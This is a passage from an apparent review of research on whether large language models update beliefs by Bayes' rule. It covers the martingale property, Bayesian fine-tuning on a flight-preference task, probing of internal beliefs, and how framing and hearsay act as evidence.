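An experimenter can test updating by asking a model for its prior, how likely it thinks the evidence is under each hypothesis, and its posterior, then checking whether the posterior follows from the other two by Bayes' rule. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, did this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models read about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They estimated the chance that each was the doctor, before and after learning that one of them had recently performed surgery. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery.

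The reported posteriors were close to those that Bayes' rule implied, but the task hardly tests whether the models combined a prior with evidence. In at least 99% of trials, the models said that no nurses perform surgery, so whoever performed the surgery had to be the doctor, whatever the prior. Claude's posteriors also depended on the order of the questions. All 210 were 100% when it estimated the surgery rates first, but the median was 95% when it estimated them last. All the questions were in one conversation, so estimating the rates first may have led Claude to give more weight to its estimate that no nurses perform surgery.

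Bayes' rule also requires a belief to have no predictable drift. In the patient example, 30 of 80 patients test positive, which raises the chance of illness to 30%, and 50 test negative, which lowers it to 2%. The average posterior is

$$\frac{30}{80} \times 30\% + \frac{50}{80} \times 2\% = 12.5\%$$

which equals the prior. A belief whose expected future value always equals its present value has the martingale property. An agent that expects to be more worried after the test, whatever the result, should already be more worried now.

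Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested this property by having models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one context. Each answer became part of the text before the next. With $A_1, \dots, A_n$ for the answers so far and $\theta_n$ for the model's probabilities for the next one, the property requires

$$E[\theta_{n+k} \mid A_1, \dots, A_n] = \theta_n$$

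The model receives no outside information, so its average probabilities should not change. For Llama 3.1 8B, they drifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then leveled off. Falck and colleagues had earlier found violations of this expectation in artificial tasks such as generating random numbers.

Two remedies reduced the drift, and combining them worked best. The first takes answers the model gave independently to the ordinary question and puts them in the prompt as "seeds". The second trains the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones. The table shows how often Llama answered three sets of questions correctly.

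| Method | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 78.0% | 80.5% | 61.2% |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 80.7% | 61.2% |
| Trained model, five seeds | 77.0% | 80.5% | 62.2% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it cannot reach immediately. The second row makes this doubtful, because the beliefs the model settles on without seeds are much less accurate than its first answer to an ordinary question. The instruction to keep answering may have changed the task, and the model's later answers may be stable partly because it imitates its earlier ones.

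They also point out that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian updating but not sufficient. A model that stays at 12.5% whatever the test result also has no drift, but it ignores the evidence. Bayesian updating also requires that the order of independent pieces of evidence not matter. The review *Everything Is Prediction* reports that models' predictions depend on the order of the examples in a prompt.

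### Training models to update

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had a model learn a simulated traveler's preferences from choices. In each of five rounds, the traveler picks one of three flights according to fixed tastes for departure time, duration, stops and price. The model recommends a flight, then sees which one the traveler wanted. A program that starts with all 624 possible travelers equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

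Most of the eight models tested hardly improved. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B improved most, from 45% to 58%. All eight models are now old, and none is a current-generation reasoning model.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models in two ways, using examples either of an assistant that always picked the right flight or of the Bayesian program's best guesses, including its mistakes. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

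| Model | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The models learned more from Bayesian guesses than from the right answers. A plausible reason is that the evidence in the early rounds does not determine the right answer, so a model trained on right answers gets little practice in judging what the evidence supports. The benefit carried over to tasks outside the training. Models trained on Bayesian guesses about flights scored 59–66% on hotels, up from 36–41%, and improved at choosing products in an online shop.

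The low scores before training reflect two of the four assumptions, the one about priors and the one about updating. When real people replaced the simulated travelers, the untrained models did well from the start but still didn't improve over the rounds. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to predictable tastes, such as a preference for cheaper flights. The simulated travelers were as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones, so part of the shortfall came from a prior that fit real people better. The evidence of weak updating is the lack of improvement over the rounds.

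Better recommendations do not prove that the trained models hold Bayesian beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the same models' internals in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. Gemma's recommendations matched the Bayesian program's 84% of the time after Bayesian training and 69% after training on right answers. Probes also recovered the program's beliefs about the traveler more accurately from the middle layers of the Bayesian-trained model. Inserting a different belief into those layers partly changed the model's recommendations, though no single layer accounted for the whole effect.

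The model trained on right answers held more information about the traveler than its recommendations used. Giving it the other model's internal beliefs improved its match with the Bayesian program, but not to the same level. A model can therefore form a reasonable belief and still fail to act on it. Similarly, when Qiu and colleagues asked models to rate the traveler's tastes and calculated the best flight from those ratings, the calculated recommendations were generally better than the models' own.

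### When the wording is evidence

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that two logically equivalent descriptions can still carry different information, because a listener can learn something from the speaker's choice between them. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full. A listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably infer that someone drank from it, even though "half full" describes the same amount of water.

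Suppose a listener thinks a medical treatment is equally likely to be better or worse than the alternatives. Doctors describe better treatments by their survival rate 80% of the time and worse ones 40% of the time, and otherwise use the death rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the treatment is better is 67% after the survival wording and 25% after the death wording. The listener could therefore accept the treatment in one case and refuse it in the other, with the same prior, the same utility function and perfect updating.

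In the advice experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a user who mentions a 40% chance of failure may be more worried about failing than one who mentions a 60% chance of success. An adviser who treats the wording as evidence about what the user wants would therefore be more cautious in the first case.

This defense makes the claim that a model has stable preferences impossible to refute, because somebody can invent an inference to justify any shift in choices. The explanation therefore needs a separate measurement of what the model inferred. An experimenter could ask the model, in a fresh context under each wording, how likely the treatment is to be better than the alternatives. If the answer is the same under both wordings, the inference can't explain the shift in choices. If it differs, the experimenter still has to check that the difference is large enough to explain the shift, given the model's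 cost ratio.

Another test is to tell the model that a coin flip decided the wording, which makes the wording uninformative. If the model's choices then stop shifting between framings, the shift probably came from an inference about the speaker. A shift that remains suggests another cause, though the model may also have ignored what it was told about the coin.

The third check is the martingale property, which requires the updated beliefs, weighted by how likely each wording is, to average to the original belief. In the treatment example, the listener expects the survival wording 60% of the time, and $0.6 \times 67\% + 0.4 \times 25\%$ is 50%, the original belief. If one wording raises the belief, the other must lower it. A model that becomes more optimistic than its prior under both wordings is not updating on the wording as a Bayesian would.

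*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured such inferences directly. In separate calls, models estimated the probability of a statement about an everyday scene before and after reading one new sentence that either supported the statement or counted against it. One version introduced the new sentence with "Here is something else you learned" and the other with "Someone said that". This difference in framing ought to matter, since an anonymous report is weaker evidence than a known fact.

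In all 15 configurations, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. In 13 of them, the hearsay wording reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points, which is sensible because doubt about a speaker should shrink an update toward zero. But hearsay also made models more likely to move in the wrong direction in the seven configurations for which Jhang reports this. Such a reversal would be reasonable only if the speaker were more likely to say something false than true, and nothing in the prompt suggests that. The data don't show how large a correct update would be, so they can't show whether the models discounted hearsay by the right amount.

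Jhang also found a practical problem with asking for probabilities. A model that already reports 100% cannot raise its estimate when it reads supporting evidence. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one made answers of 0% or 100% less common in every configuration, but in most configurations it also made the models respond less to new evidence.

### Frames that set the prior

Caplin and Martin hold the prior fixed and let the frame change what an agent takes in. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, do the reverse. In their model, a sender chooses a frame $c$, such as an advertising slogan, before learning the true state $\omega$. The frame gives the receiver a prior $\mu_c$. The sender then sends a signal $s$, which has probability $\pi(s \mid \omega)$ in state $\omega$, and the receiver updates by Bayes' rule:

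$$\mu_c(\omega \mid s) = \frac{\mu_c(\omega)\,\pi(s \mid \omega)}{\sum_{\omega'} \mu_c(\omega')\,\pi(s \mid \omega')}$$

Dütting and colleagues leave open how the frame produces the prior. The prior may be inferred from how people usually talk, as Sher and McKenzie propose, or it may come from an association with no such justification.

In the earlier example, the model reported a posterior of 20% instead of 30% after a positive test, either because the prompt called the visit a routine screening or because the model misread a tangled description of the test. These explanations predict different posteriors after a negative test, so an experimenter can distinguish them by asking the model for that probability too.

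| Evidence | Original wording | Lower prior (1 in 13) | Same prior, misread test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| Positive test | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Negative test | 2% | 1.2% | 6.7% |

If the frame changes only the prior, it divides the odds of illness by the same number, here about 1.7, whatever the evidence. If it changes only how the model reads the test, the two posteriors move closer together and the belief before the test stays the same. Choices alone would not show that the prior had changed, because a change in the cost ratio affects choices in the same way as multiplying the odds by a constant.

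The experiment by Dütting and colleagues did not test this. They gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 a slogan and product description from the clothing company Patagonia, without naming it. Each model estimated ten times how likely a fashion-conscious customer would consider each of the four combinations of chic or functional and durable or not durable. For comparison, 55 people judged which of two combinations this customer would consider more likely, and the researchers converted these judgments into probabilities. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the human ones. Claude ranked the four combinations in the same order but gave noticeably different probabilities.

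This shows that a model can predict the beliefs that one advertisement produces in people. The comparison with people covered only one frame, and both the people and the models were judging somebody else's belief. The models then wrote new slogans and improved them over several rounds, but the scores came from beliefs that GPT-5.2 estimated and responses that a program calculated. Nobody measured whether a human or artificial customer updated by Bayes' rule after seeing a discount.

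Dütting and colleagues suggest that when a language model makes the decision itself, researchers can ask it for the belief that a frame produces. This works only if the model bases its decision on the belief it reports, which Yamin and colleagues found for some models and tasks but not others. Stating a probability in the prompt doesn't avoid the problem, because doing so also changed the costs implied by the decisions of the models they tested.
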